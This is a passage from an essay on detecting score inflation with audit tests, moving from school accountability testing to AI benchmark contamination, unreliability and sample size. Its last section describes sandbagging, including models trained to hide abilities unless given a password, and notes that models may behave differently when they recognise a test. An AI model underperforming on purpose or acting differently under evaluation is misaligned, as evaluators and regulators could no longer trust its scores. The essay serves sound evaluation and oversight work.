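The school under heavy pressure leads by 15 points on ordinary questions but by only 2 on audit questions. Using leads instead of gains in the inflation formula, we find that about 87% of the 15-point lead comes from preparation for the usual kind of question.

The Institute of Education Sciences' *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability by Improving Validity Under High-Stakes Conditions* (2011) describes a five-year federal grant of about $1.56 million to Koretz's team at Harvard, partly to develop these assessments. New York State supplied pupils' answers to individual questions and let the team try new designs. Koretz, Jennings and colleagues published three pilot studies in 2016 and reported signs of score inflation on the state's mathematics tests.

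Audit questions give imprecise results for a small school because each pupil can answer only a few of them. If test writers reuse the questions, teachers will learn to expect them. Audit questions also would not detect cheating by an adult who corrects the whole answer sheet, because scores on both kinds of question would rise.

For AI, a regulator could mix new audit questions into a test that developers already know. Developers could not give their models extra help on the audit questions alone, because they would not know which questions those were.

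### Permanent audit tests

England created a permanent audit test for its GCSE exams. Since 2017, Ofqual, the exams regulator, has given the National Reference Test in English and mathematics to a sample of pupils shortly before their GCSEs. The questions are secret and stay largely the same each year, and individual pupils and schools get no results. Examiners normally keep the share of pupils who get each GCSE grade fairly stable, so they need independent evidence of whether a year group is stronger than the last.

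Reusing secret questions makes scores easy to compare from year to year. Reuse would be riskier for AI evaluations than for school tests, because a developer that recorded the questions once could train on them before the next round.

An audit test also needs steady funding and staff, as NAEP's recent history shows. The Hechinger Report, an education news organisation, reported in March 2025 that NCES, the agency responsible for NAEP, had shrunk from about 100 employees to 3. The next month, NAEP's governing board dropped more than a dozen tests planned for later years. It kept the reading and mathematics tests that federal law requires, which outside contractors mostly administer. NCES still published its comparison of state standards in 2026, but with so few experts of its own, it is less likely to notice problems.

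A government that wants to audit AI evaluations would need to protect the auditor's budget in the same way. If it ended the audit after a few years, the developers' scores would look just as precise, but nobody could tell whether those scores still reflected real ability.

### Fresh questions for AI models

Researchers have already audited an AI benchmark with a parallel test. GSM8K is a public set of school mathematics problems that developers used for years to compare models. Hugh Zhang and colleagues had people write about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). The researchers checked that people found the two sets about equally hard and that the solutions took similar numbers of steps.

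Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems word for word tended to drop more, which suggests that some had partly memorised the test. Today's best models solve problems like these easily, so the study is now useful mainly for its method.

GSM1k measured a gap between two scores at one time. To estimate how much of an improvement is inflated, an evaluator needs both scores from before and after the improvement. The model in the earlier example refused 150 of 200 dangerous requests before further training and 196 afterwards. If its refusals on new requests rose from 150 to 190, the inflated share of the improvement is 1 − (40 ÷ 46), or 13%. If they rose only to 156, it is 87%.

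Koretz and colleagues faced the problem that practice on one test could raise the score on the other. AI evaluators can avoid this by giving the two tests to separate copies of the same model. But a model may still behave differently if it recognises the audit as a test.

Evaluators will need to repeat such audits after a law takes effect. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026) endorses earlier research showing that evidence gathered when little depends on a test is not enough to justify using it for accountability. A benchmark that measures models' abilities well while only researchers use it may become a bad measure once its results can delay a release.

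### Inflation and unreliability

A model can do worse on a second test for reasons other than inflation. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, 2026) has 544 questions that people find easy, based on questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

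This drop measures unreliability. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of answering any question correctly, and each attempt is independent. Its chance of being right five times in a row is only 86%, even if it has never seen the questions before:

0.97^5 = 0.86

The 97% accurately measures how often the model is right, but it would mislead someone who needs to know how often the model gets the same question right every time. A safety regulator may care more about the 86%, since a safeguard that works on one attempt and fails on the next gives little protection. To find inflation in such results, an evaluator would have to compare scores on the original questions with scores on variants, using the same number of tries for both.

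In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to detect contamination without writing new questions. They took 100 multiple-choice questions from a public benchmark. In the clean version, one copy of a model passed the full question to another copy, which answered it. In the noisy version, between one and nine copies each deleted part of the question, reworded it and added irrelevant material, and the answering copy saw only their combined output.

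Depending on the number of copies, between 4 and 10 of the 12 models did better on the damaged questions than on the clean ones, even though damaged questions should be harder to answer. The number peaked at 10 models with eight copies. With nine copies, the 12 models together corrected 180 of their earlier wrong answers and got 116 of their earlier right answers wrong, a net gain of 64 out of 1,200 answers, or about 5 percentage points. Song and colleagues think the fragments triggered recall of benchmark material from the models' training.

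There are other possible explanations. Nine rewordings together may describe a question more clearly than one copy's attempt to pass it on, and some copies may have hinted at the answer despite instructions not to. Repeating the experiment with newly written questions, which models could not remember, would help to separate these explanations. Even if Song and colleagues are right, their method measures how strongly a model reacts to possible reminders of a benchmark, not how many points contamination added to the score.

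The table compares the three methods.

| Method | Result to look for | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| New questions of equal difficulty, as in GSM1k | A lower score on the new questions | Inflation, and roughly how much |
| Repeated tries and variants, as in *Humanity's First Exam* | A lower score when every try must be right | Unreliability |
| Damaged questions, as in Song and colleagues' experiment | A higher score on the damaged questions | Possible contamination, but not how much it adds |

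### How many questions an audit needs

A small audit can easily miss inflation or find it where there is none. Suppose a model would answer 90% of all possible questions like those on a known test, but only 80% of equally hard questions of a new kind. An evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which statisticians call 80% power, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. The number of questions needed on each form is:

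n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle part of the formula measures how much the two scores vary by chance. The evaluator therefore needs about 200 questions on each form, or 400 in all, and many more to detect a smaller difference.

| True scores on known and new questions | Questions needed on each form |
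|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | About 200 |
| 90% and 85% | About 680 |
| 90% and 88% | About 3,800 |

The questions must also be independent. If an evaluator writes 20 hacking tasks and makes ten slight variations of each, a model that can't do one variation will probably fail the other nine, so the 200 tasks may provide little more information than the original 20. Similarly, running each task ten times gives a more accurate success rate for those tasks but doesn't show how the model would do on others.

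An evaluator can use fewer questions by writing each new one to be about as hard as a specific old one, then comparing results within each pair. Even so, 200 long, realistic tasks would be expensive, so a regulator would probably have to check for score inflation mainly with short tasks.

### When the reported score may be too low

All these audits check for scores that are too high. They suit safety evaluations, where a developer wants a high score, but the score on a dangerous-capability test is more likely to be too low. Suppose a developer gives its model poor tools and reports that it completed 12% of a set of hacking tasks. An auditor writes 200 new tasks, gives the model the same tools and gets 11%. The two scores nearly match, but neither measures what the model could do with better tools.

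The auditor should therefore look for hidden ability by putting more effort into elicitation. One way is to train a copy of the model briefly on a few examples of successful work, then test it on different tasks. If 20 examples raise its success rate from 12% to 45%, the model probably had most of the ability already, because 20 examples are too few to teach a complicated skill from nothing. The inflation formula then has a counterpart:

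hidden share = 1 − (reported score ÷ best score the auditor can get)

In this case it is 1 − (12 ÷ 45), or 73%.

Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to do badly unless the instructions included a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. A few good examples were often enough to recover it fully. A model that hides an ability in some other way might be harder to unlock, so an auditor who finds nothing has shown only that any such ability is not easy to recover.

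New tasks are still useful if the developer may have trained the model to fail a particular test. A model that scores 12% on known tasks and 40% on new ones of equal difficulty has probably lost only the ability to do tasks that look like the test. New tasks can also help a developer whose model looks more dangerous than it is. If the model scored 60% on known tasks because it remembered published solutions, but completes only 15% of new tasks even with good tools, the developer has a reasonable case for lighter safeguards.
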